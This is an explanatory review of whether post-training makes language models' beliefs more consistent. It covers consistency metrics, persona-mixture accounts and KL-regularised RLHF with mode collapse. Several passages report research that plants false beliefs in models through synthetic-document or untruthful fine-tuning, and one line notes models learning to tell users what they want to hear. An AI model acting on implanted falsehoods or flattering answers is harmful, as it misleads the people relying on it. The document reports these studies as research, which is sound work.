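# Whether post-training makes a language model's beliefs more consistent: comparisons of base and post-trained models

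## What is compared, and how consistency is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, they train the network to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. During post-training, they train the base model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or work through problems, which produces the kind of assistant most people know. Both versions can give contradictory answers when someone rewords a question. Researchers compare them to learn whether post-training gives the model something like settled opinions or mostly changes the style of its answers.

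To test whether a base model is consistent about which television network first aired the comedy *Seinfeld* (NBC), a researcher might give it three unfinished sentences: "Seinfeld originally aired on", "Seinfeld premiered on" and "The network that first showed Seinfeld was". The model could complete the first with NBC and the last with ABC. It could complete the second with a date, which is a valid continuation but doesn't name a network. If the researcher then asks whether "Seinfeld did not originally air on NBC" is true or false, the model might answer "true", contradicting its first completion.

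The post-trained version will probably treat all three wordings as questions, which removes the problem with the date. It can still name different networks. It can also name NBC every time and then agree with the negated statement. In that case, the model has become more consistent across wordings but fails the test of consistency under negation. Neither result settles whether the model has a single judgement about *Seinfeld* that all its answers draw on.

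### The stages of training

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that developers pretrain a model by showing it the opening of a passage, letting it predict what follows, and adjusting its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that nothing in this procedure aims at consistency. A base model gives matching answers to two wordings of the same prompt only if learning to predict text has happened to teach it to do so.

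Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict text, but the text is now example prompts with the responses that the developers want.

In preference optimisation, people or a judge model compare several responses to one prompt and pick the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those choices and then reward the language model for responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the second model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models more conversational and better "at telling users what they want to hear". Much of what a model learns from these comparisons concerns the form of its answers. In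 *Olmo 3*, for example, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) chose preference data for one of their models partly to encourage shorter answers, and answer length has no bearing on what the model takes to be true.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematics answer is right or code passes its tests. Ettinger and colleagues also extended their reinforcement learning to general chat, where no exact check exists, so RLVR and preference optimisation are not sharply separate.

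The boundary between base and post-trained models is also not entirely clear. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and written-out reasoning late in their base model's training, to prepare it for post-training. It still counts as a base model because it was only predicting text. But it had already seen a good deal of assistant-style material, so a comparison that starts from it may understate the effect of such material.

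### Which models come in both versions

The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is about the best material available for these comparisons. It has base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, an Instruct version that gives short, direct answers and a Think version that writes out its reasoning first. It also has an RL-Zero version, made by applying reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter base model without instruction tuning first. Ettinger and colleagues also released intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can measure consistency after instruction tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous generation, which has base and Instruct versions at three sizes and went through the same three stages.

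Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models also come in base and post-trained versions, though not at every size. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model. The developers of these models seldom disclose their training data, which makes it harder to tell which part of post-training produced a given change.

None of the leading closed models appears to have a public base version. The nearest thing is an older OpenAI model, *davinci-002*, whose page describes it as a replacement for the GPT-3 base models, "not trained with instruction following". In its *GPT-4 API general availability* announcement, OpenAI said it had no plans to publicly release new models on the interface that serves these base models. Davinci-002 may also be gone by now. A third-party list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives its last day as 28 September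 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* sets 23 October for versions that customers have fine-tuned. A few outsiders have used the base version of GPT-4. One of them reports in a forum post, *impressions from base gpt 4*, that it imitated the poster's own voice and views quite well, but that a prompt could easily steer it into very different ones. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates a difficulty with base models. When a model will continue a text in any voice, it is unclear whose opinion an answer expresses.

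GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* found, through interviews with researchers and a literature survey, that limited access to models curtails certain research projects. Because of this limited access, direct comparisons of base and post-trained versions rely on open models, and any conclusion about the strongest closed systems is an extrapolation.

### Three measures of consistency

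The standard measure of paraphrase consistency comes from ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar and colleagues built by hand. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X was born in Y", with between eight and nine wordings per relation on average. The researcher fills in the subject, leaves the object blank and records the model's top answer for each wording. A fact with n wordings yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and the score is the share of pairs that match:

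*paraphrase consistency = (pairs of wordings with the same top answer) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)*

If the three *Seinfeld* wordings produce NBC, NBC and ABC, one pair in three agrees and the score is 33%. With ten wordings and one answer that differs from the rest, 36 of the 45 pairs agree and the score is 80%. Scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of wordings.

Elazar and colleagues took two precautions that later work does not always repeat. They computed the score only for the 31 relations with a single right answer, because answering that Greece borders Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another is not a contradiction. They also restricted the model's choices to a list of possible answers for each relation, which rules out completions like the date in the *Seinfeld* example. With these precautions, the most consistent network they tested, BERT-large,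 scored 61.1%. That result is now old, and BERT fills in blanks, whereas current models continue a text.

Elazar and colleagues' baseline always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate, which shows that answers can agree perfectly across wordings even when they don't depend on the subject. Elazar and colleagues therefore also reported a stricter measure, which counts a fact as correct only when every wording produces the correct answer. BERT-large scored 29.5% on this measure, compared with 48.1% on ordinary accuracy.

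For negation consistency, researchers can use probabilities. Let P(s) be the probability that the model gives to a statement's being true, which one can read from the weight it puts on "true" as against "false" as its next word. A statement and its negation cannot both hold and cannot both fail, so the two probabilities ought to sum to one:

*negation gap = | P(s) + P(not s) − 1 |*

A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to "Seinfeld originally aired on NBC" and 0.4 to its negation has a gap of 0.3, because the two should sum to 1. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model knows the facts, since a model can also get it by answering 0.5 to everything or by being confidently and consistently wrong.

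A cruder method only counts whether the answer flips. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, used it on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They negated one of the sentences and checked whether ChatGPT changed its verdict. It kept the same verdict in 26.0% of cases, which were counted as inconsistent. Some of these were not real contradictions, because if ChatGPT had wrongly judged the original pair to differ in meaning, "different" was the correct verdict on the negated pair. When Jang and Lukasiewicz counted only the items that ChatGPT had originally got right, the figure fell to 7.0%. Two studies of negation can therefore report rates that differ severalfold just because they count different items.

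A model may also fail at negation because it handles the word "not" badly, regardless of what it has stored about the fact. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested how well models read negation. Crowdworkers took Wikipedia passages containing a negation, reworded it, changed its scope or reversed it, and wrote questions about what the negation implied. The best model at the time answered correctly across a whole group of these edits in 42% of cases, compared with 81% for people. The passages contained all the relevant facts, so these were failures of comprehension rather than belief.

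Cross-prompt consistency concerns everything around the question: the instructions, the answer format, the examples that precede it. A common summary is the spread in accuracy over a set of prompts:

*spread = highest accuracy under any prompt − lowest accuracy under any prompt*

The spread in accuracy between two prompts can be zero even when the answers have little in common, because a model may score 50% under each prompt by getting entirely different questions right. It is safer to report agreement question by question as well. Consistency scores also depend on the prompt. Jang and Lukasiewicz ran GPT-4 with two prompt designs and measured how often a paraphrase changed its answer. On a test of word meanings, the rate was 12.9% with the first design and 6.4% with the second. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the second design did worse, at 23.5% against 19.0%.

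A base model does best with an unfinished sentence or a few worked examples, while its post-trained version is trained to respond to a user's message in a chat. Any single prompt will therefore suit one of them better, and a gap in their scores may reflect only the prompt format.

### Agreement across wordings and variety among samples

All three measures compare answers to different inputs, whereas output diversity is how much repeated samples differ when the input stays the same. Much of the dispute about post-training depends on whether people distinguish consistency from output diversity, and a little arithmetic shows how easy they are to confuse.

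A language model does not strictly have an answer to a question. It has a probability for each possible answer, and a program either takes the most probable one or draws a sample. Write p₁(a) for the probability of answer a under one wording and p₂(a) for its probability under another. If a researcher draws one sample for each wording, the chance that the two agree is the sum of p₁(a) × p₂(a) over all answers. Suppose that only NBC and ABC are in play:

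| Probability of NBC, wording 1 | Probability of NBC, wording 2 | Do the top answers agree? | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | 0.905 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | no | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | no | 0.095 |

In the top row, wording has no effect, but sampled answers agree only 52% of the time. Suppose post-training then concentrates the model's output and moves it to the second row. Sampled agreement rises to about 90%, even though wording still has no effect. A researcher who compared top answers would find full agreement in both cases and report no change.

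The lower rows show the opposite effect. The two wordings lead the model to favour different networks, so concentrating the output sharply lowers the sampled score. Lower diversity (called mode collapse when extreme) therefore raises agreement only when both wordings already favour the same answer. A model can be completely predictable on each wording and still contradict itself between them every time. A report of higher consistency therefore means little unless we know whether the researchers sampled or took the top answer, and how diversity changed for a single prompt.

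When a model reasons before it answers, samples for the same prompt may differ because the model reasoned its way to different conclusions, and not only because of random variation in the final word. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several independent stretches of reasoning about the same case, then drew several probability estimates after each stretch. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which stretch of reasoning preceded them.

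### What would count as a belief

None of these scores measures belief as such. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) start from an undemanding philosophical definition of a belief as a state that carries information and is separate from any motive. A system with beliefs should respond to new information and show some logical consistency. They stress that these properties come in degrees, because a strict threshold would also exclude many sincere human beliefs.

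They then measured the properties in small networks of about 100 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on question answering and fact checking. Paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on one dataset and 25.8% on another. On the first dataset, it was 91.8% when the model's original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong, so consistency correlated with knowledge. The networks did worse on the logical tests. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, but the networks made this kind of inference only 16.5% of the time. The models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason not to treat paraphrase consistency as a proxy for the other properties.

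Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they look inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for what a probe finds, each a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly be right.
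- Coherence: it should respect logic and probability, and it should not change when someone rephrases the statement.
- Uniformity: one and the same way of reading it should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model should actually rely on it in producing text, so that altering the representation alters the answers.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence. Earlier probes distinguished true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Coherence alone is too permissive, since a representation of "most Westerners believe this" would be about as coherent as one of "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein consider uniformity the standard most open to revision. They grant that it requires a single representation partly for researchers' convenience,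 and that a network might track truth in a more piecemeal way.

Smolin and Wilder take the opposite route and stay with behaviour, but they ask much more of it than a match between two paraphrases. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The test is whether one number per case, a degree of belief z that they infer from some of the answers, predicts the others. For a yes-or-no decision j their model is

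*logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)*

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants for each prompt, with β above zero so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weak models did much worse. This goes some way to answering Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about behaviour, at least for strong models and for decisions of this kind. But Smolin and Wilder order their models by capability and not by stage of training, and the strongest are closed systems with no public base version. Their results therefore leave open whether post-training had any part in the coherence they found.

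There are three views of what post-training contributes. The first, belief unification, is that post-training gives the model one set of beliefs, so that a single stored judgement determines its answers about a claim, the claim's negation and related claims, however people ask. The second, surface uniformity, is that post-training makes the model's outputs more alike from one occasion to the next without unifying whatever produces them. The third is that the model's beliefs, to the extent it has any, form during pretraining, and post-training mainly changes how it expresses them.

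## The view that post-training gives the model one set of beliefs

The argument for this view starts from the fact that pretraining text comes from many writers who disagree. A health agency writes that COVID vaccines are safe, while a conspiracy site writes that the shots cause cancer, and a base model learns to predict both. The wording of a prompt is evidence about what kind of page it comes from and who is likely to be writing, so a base model may contradict itself because different wordings lead it to predict different writers. If post-training makes the model answer as one writer, the assistant, most of these contradictions should disappear. This argument combines claims from different researchers, some of whom would not accept its conclusion.

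### A base model as a mixture of speakers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy version of the problem, using an imagined encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles without author labels and trained a small network to predict them.

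The articles the network generated contradicted one another, but each tended to follow one author's beliefs. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. He concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition, because the beliefs belong to the authors it models in a particular context. He directs this remark partly at Hase and colleagues, who had measured the beliefs of whole networks.

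Andreas also cites results on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any information about the test questions, so the change came from who seemed to be answering.

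One can write this idea as a sum over possible speakers:

*P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(answer | speaker)*

Suppose there are only two speakers. Speaker A, the health agency, has a 0.95 probability of saying that COVID vaccines are safe, and speaker B, the conspiracy site, has a 0.10 probability of saying so. The question "What do studies show about the safety of COVID vaccines?" sounds like it belongs on A's kind of page, so the model gives A a weight of 0.8. The question "Are the shots they keep pushing on us actually safe?" sounds more like B's, so the model gives A a weight of only 0.4.

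| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Probability of asserting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first wording | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78 |
| Base model, second wording | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.44 |
| Post-trained model, either wording | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.92 |

A researcher who took the base model's top answer would record a contradiction, although neither speaker has changed their mind. The contradiction disappears once post-training fixes the weights, even if the model learns nothing about vaccines.

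The formula assumes that wording matters only as evidence about the speaker. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version in which the context can also affect what a given speaker says. The difference matters if a model handles the word "not" badly, or recalls a fact more easily under one wording than another, because holding the speaker constant won't remove the resulting inconsistency.

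### How post-training could fix the speaker

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the prompt, because developers want an assistant with a consistent voice. They regard this as a loss, since they want models that can imitate different people. Their comparisons of base and post-trained pairs fit the claim. Base models predicted human dialogue about as well as their own output, whereas post-trained models predicted their own output very well and human dialogue much less well. This shows that post-training narrowed the range of speakers, or at least of styles, but not that the remaining speaker has consistent opinions.

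*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the narrowing might work. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. A forum copy of the essay, *the persona selection model*, states the idea formally. It describes the base model as starting with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example is then evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the desired response and reduces the weight of those that predicted something else.

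If this is right, training on one subject should change answers on others, because it changes the model's picture of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then also gave 38 as the number of US states. The training examples didn't involve American geography, but someone who used those bird names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century. This result is more interesting for belief unification than a stable answer to one question, because changing the speaker also changed a set of related beliefs.

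In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea with truthfulness. They fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on questions about unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automated judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%. Training on ordinary question-answering data produced no improvement, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. Training on a fifth of the data worked about as well as training on four-fifths, which suggests that fine-tuning selected a kind of speaker the model could already represent.

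Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could raise its score by learning to say "no" more often. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training still lowered it to 31%. Alpaca had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what further training can do to a post-trained model and doesn't compare that model with its base version.

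Post-training can probably select a generally truthful speaker only if the pretraining text contains people who are truthful about many things and have something recognisable in common. Joshi and colleagues found evidence for this condition by training small networks on arithmetic from invented authors, where each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some authors were reliable across operators and others unreliable, the networks correctly extended an author's habits to an operator they hadn't seen that author use. When each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, the networks showed no clear pattern, even though the data contained all the true answers.

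Even then, the speaker isn't completely fixed. *The Assistant Axis* finds a direction in several models' activations that tracks how far a model is operating as its default assistant. Movement along this direction predicts "persona drift", in which a model slips into behaviour uncharacteristic of the assistant. In the forum copy of their essay, Marks and colleagues state explicitly that the Assistant need not be a single coherent character across contexts. Post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the conversation can still shift that distribution. So the weight of 0.97 in the table may be reasonable for a short factual question but too high for a long or unusual conversation.

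### Many wordings with one desired response

A second argument for unification is that learning to respond similarly to differently worded instructions may teach a model a general habit of ignoring differences in wording that don't affect the meaning. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) observe in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* that instruction datasets express the same task in many ways. For example, one user asks for a summary, another asks for the gist, and a third types "tl;dr", but all three want much the same response. Fierro and colleagues also found that most of the instruction-tuned models they tested were more consistent than their base model.

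The argument is plausible for paraphrases, but it gives less support to the view that post-training gives a model one set of beliefs. Learning that two requests for a summary are equivalent doesn't teach a model that a claim and its negation can't both be true. Instruction tuning could also make a model more sensitive to wording in some ways. Kang and colleagues note that post-trained models react more to words they interpret as instructions, including implicit ones. For instance, a model asked to "explain why" a false claim is true may give an explanation, even if it would have corrected the claim in response to a neutral question.

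### Whether choosing a speaker amounts to having a belief

One objection is that a model can play the same character consistently without believing what the character says. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make the point with the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the answers.

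Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying system has no beliefs, and that a conversation with it is "role-play all the way down". They are mainly discussing base models, though, and recalling a fact differs from choosing a secret object in a game of twenty questions. Nothing in training determines which object the model should pick, but a great deal of training text supports the answer that Paris is the capital of France. If a model answers as the same well-informed character in every conversation, and that character always draws on the same stored fact, then the fact functions as a belief. That is enough for belief unification, which doesn't require the model to be sincere.

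The reply is weaker if the network stores several judgements and picks between them. In their arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to read both the true and the false answer from the network just before it responded. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whether or not the author in the prompt was reliable. Probes for an unrelated operation did much worse. The network had apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the author. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make models more truthful by changing only the selection. A four-layer network trained on arithmetic is weak evidence about large models, but it shows how a model could answer consistently while keeping the beliefs of the speakers it no longer imitates.

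### Predicting the assistant or being the assistant

Two competing hypotheses about post-trained models differ on this distinction. The "predictor" hypothesis is that the network predicts what its assistant character would say, including the character's mistakes. The "just-persona" hypothesis is that the network contains no predictor separate from the character, so the character has all of the network's knowledge. Post-training fully unifies the model's beliefs only if the just-persona hypothesis is true, because a predictor needs one record of what is true and another of what the assistant believes, and the two can differ.

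*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an attempt to distinguish between the hypotheses. The experimenters generated about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. For example, some documents described Qwen3 as wrongly denying that lipoic acid is a cofactor for a particular enzyme. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these documents, then asked it about Qwen3's beliefs and about the biochemistry. Some system prompts told the model that it was Qwen3, and one told it that it was Claude. If the model predicts what its persona would say, it should get the biochemistry wrong as Qwen3 and right as Claude. Under the just-persona hypothesis, it should get the biochemistry right in both roles, because it knows the truth and wants to be helpful.

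Under every system prompt, the model learned what the documents said about Qwen3. It also stated the false biochemistry more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, which supports the predictor hypothesis. But the effect was moderate, and it was much smaller when the false claim could hurt the user, such as the claim that a toxic gas forms only at industrial temperatures. The effect disappeared when the experimenters put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

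In another test, the experimenters taught Qwen3-32B facts from 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A good predictor of the Qwen3 character would have answered as if the character didn't know those facts. But the model declined to answer because of the cutoff only 5% of the time when told it was Qwen3, and 2% of the time when told it was Claude. The experimenters concluded that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor, but that "just Qwen3" is mostly the better description.

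That is some evidence for belief unification, but it has two gaps. First, the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents, as the experimenters acknowledge, so the predictor effect may be even smaller than it looks. Second, the experimenters tested only a post-trained model, so the results can't show whether post-training brought the character's beliefs and the network's knowledge together.

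### What the view predicts

Belief unification predicts that answers to related questions will become coherent with one another, as well as individually stable. In the vaccine example, suppose both speakers are coherent, so that A asserts the negation ("COVID vaccines are not safe") with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.90. A base model given the claim in the first wording and the negation in the style of the second assigns 0.78 to the claim and 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.56 to the negation. These add up to 1.34, a negation gap of 0.34, even though neither speaker has a gap. If the weights are fixed at 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, and the gap is zero.

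However, a zero gap is not enough, because any fixed weights would produce one. A model that always gave each speaker a weight of 0.5 would have no gap, but its answers to ten related questions, sampled in separate conversations, would almost certainly include some from A and some from B. With a weight of 0.97 on A, all ten would come from A about 74% of the time. A better test is therefore whether a whole set of answers fits one speaker. For example, a model that calls the vaccines safe should also deny that contaminants in them cause cancer.

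A model can give stable answers to individual questions without having one set of beliefs. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well in general but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Bob about the Olympics and as Alice about everything else. It would then give the same reply to every paraphrase of an Olympics question, but might still mention an athlete's 2024 gold medal when someone asked about her career.

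The prediction also depends on the chosen speaker being coherent. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its reply by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself. They suspect the model had learned both that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums. If post-training can build a character out of conflicting traits like these, fixing the speaker may just make the contradictions more regular. Andreas's O-type authors, for example, would give the same answers however people worded the questions, but would still affirm contradictory propositions.

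## The view that post-training makes output uniform without unifying beliefs

A model can become much more predictable without its judgements becoming more consistent with each other. Preference optimisation rewards responses to one prompt at a time, not agreement between answers to different prompts. A rater who prefers "*Seinfeld* first aired on NBC" to a rival reply doesn't check what the model tells someone else who asks whether the show first aired on ABC. The training also tends to concentrate the model's output on a few responses to each prompt, which makes the answers look steadier. On this view, that steadiness is most of what post-training contributes to consistency. The research on mode collapse mostly concerns the variety of stories, code and survey answers, so applying it to beliefs is an extrapolation.

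### How a small difference in reward becomes near-certainty

In RLHF, developers want the model to earn a high reward, but they also want it to stay close to the model they started from. They therefore subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

*average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)*

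Here π is the distribution of responses from the model in training, π_base is the distribution from the starting model (in practice often an instruction-tuned one), and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse. The best possible solution is

*π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y))*

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives a short proof: *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites the penalty as a bonus for spread-out output plus a bonus for responses the starting model favoured, then sets the derivative to zero. For any two responses a and b, the constant of proportionality cancels:

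*π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [π_base(a|x) / π_base(b|x)] × exp(β × [r(x, a) − r(x, b)])*

The reward gap is in the exponent, so a modest gap can make one reply far more probable than the other. Suppose the starting model answers NBC 60% of the time and ABC 40% under each of two wordings of the *Seinfeld* question. The NBC reply earns 0.1 more reward under the first wording, and the ABC reply earns 0.1 more under the second, perhaps because it is shorter or friendlier.

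| β | Probability of NBC, wording 1 | Probability of NBC, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 58% |
| 10 | 80% | 36% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.007% |

The starting model had the same top answer for both wordings. At β = 50, the trained model is almost certain of its answer each time, yet it contradicts itself almost every time. These values of β are not extreme. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make the best solution itself concentrated, so even a training run that works perfectly will lose diversity. The paper's project page gives 0.001 as an example of a low penalty weight, which corresponds to β = 1,000 here.

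*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse because every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is true, but that probability can be very small. In the bottom row of the table, ABC keeps a probability of about 1 in 33,000 under the first wording, so a researcher who drew a few hundred samples would probably never see it.

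The formula also has a Bayesian reading. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Korbak and colleagues that training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the strength of the evidence. A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 100 then counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 for the higher-reward reply. A rater's slight preference for one reply doesn't justify that much confidence in a fact about television.

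If the reward had favoured NBC under both wordings, training would have made the answers agree. A reward that reliably tracks the truth would also push the model towards compatible answers about a claim and its negation. The argument for surface uniformity is therefore strongest where raters can't check the facts, or where they care more about tone and length. The argument also depends on how the network learns, because the formula applies separately to each prompt but one network answers them all. The formula allows training to raise the reward either by changing something that many answers share, such as the speaker the network imitates, or by instilling many habits that each affect only a few answers.

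### Covering what people say and saying what people approve

The difference between the two directions of KL divergence is a common explanation for why post-trained models are narrower than base models. Suppose people answer a certain question with one of two sensible replies, 49.95% of the time each, and with gibberish the remaining 0.1%. A broad model gives each sensible reply 40% of the time and gibberish 20%. A narrow model gives the first reply 99.8% of the time, and the second reply and gibberish 0.1% each.

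| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| KL(people ‖ model), "forward" | 0.22 | 2.76 |
| KL(model ‖ people), "reverse" | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Lower values are better. The forward direction heavily penalises the narrow model for almost never giving a reply that half of people give. The reverse direction penalises the broad model for producing gibberish, but penalises the narrow model fairly lightly for the missing reply.

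Hubinger and colleagues point out that pretraining minimises the forward KL divergence, so a base model has to give a reasonable probability to everything people write, even if it sometimes produces text that nobody would write. If we treat human approval as a measure of how likely a person is to say something, RLHF resembles minimising the reverse KL divergence, because the model has to say things people approve of but need not say all of them. Hubinger and colleagues think this narrowness may even be useful for safety, since a model that often says things no human would say is a poor predictor of humans.

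*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same distinction between supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, and reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL. It adds that reinforcement learning can move the model's output towards high-reward responses without disturbing the model's existing knowledge. This fits the surface-uniformity view fairly well, because training that preserves existing knowledge may also preserve the conflicting claims the model learned from different writers.

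However, the direction of the divergence can't be the whole explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward one doesn't reliably preserve variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a limit that makes the point concrete. With a forward penalty, the probability left for everything except the top-reward strategy is at most

*(1 − the top strategy's starting probability) ÷ (β × reward gap)*

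In the first column of the *Seinfeld* table, at β = 100, this gives 0.4 ÷ (100 × 0.1) = 0.04, so NBC would still get at least 96%. Concentration still happens, but more slowly than with the reverse penalty. Both penalties preserve variety only when they are strong relative to the differences in reward.

### How researchers came to notice mode collapse

Much of the early discussion goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. Janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", davinci gave varied replies. Text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, often with over 99% probability on each successive token. It gave almost the same reply when asked whether AIs are real. As a commenter on a later post pointed out, OpenAI had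 built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, so post-training may not account for all the differences janus saw.

Janus also edited these replies partway through and let the model continue. The model usually went along with the edit for a sentence or so, then concluded again that it is up to the individual to decide. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, didn't make text-davinci-002 as varied as davinci. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

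The most relevant test for consistency was a request for a random number between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change its top choice, but an entirely different prompt often did, commonly to 33 or 42, and its confidence stayed quite high. Davinci's slight bias toward 42 changed little across prompts, except those that described a dice roll. Text-davinci-002 was therefore more predictable than davinci on any one prompt but, in this respect, less consistent across prompts. A random number isn't a belief, but this is the pattern we would expect if post-training made output uniform without unifying beliefs.

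The post originally blamed RLHF. Janus then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Commenters explained that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so the fine-tuning might have copied a narrowness that RLHF had created in one of them. OpenAI hadn't published enough about those models for anyone to check.

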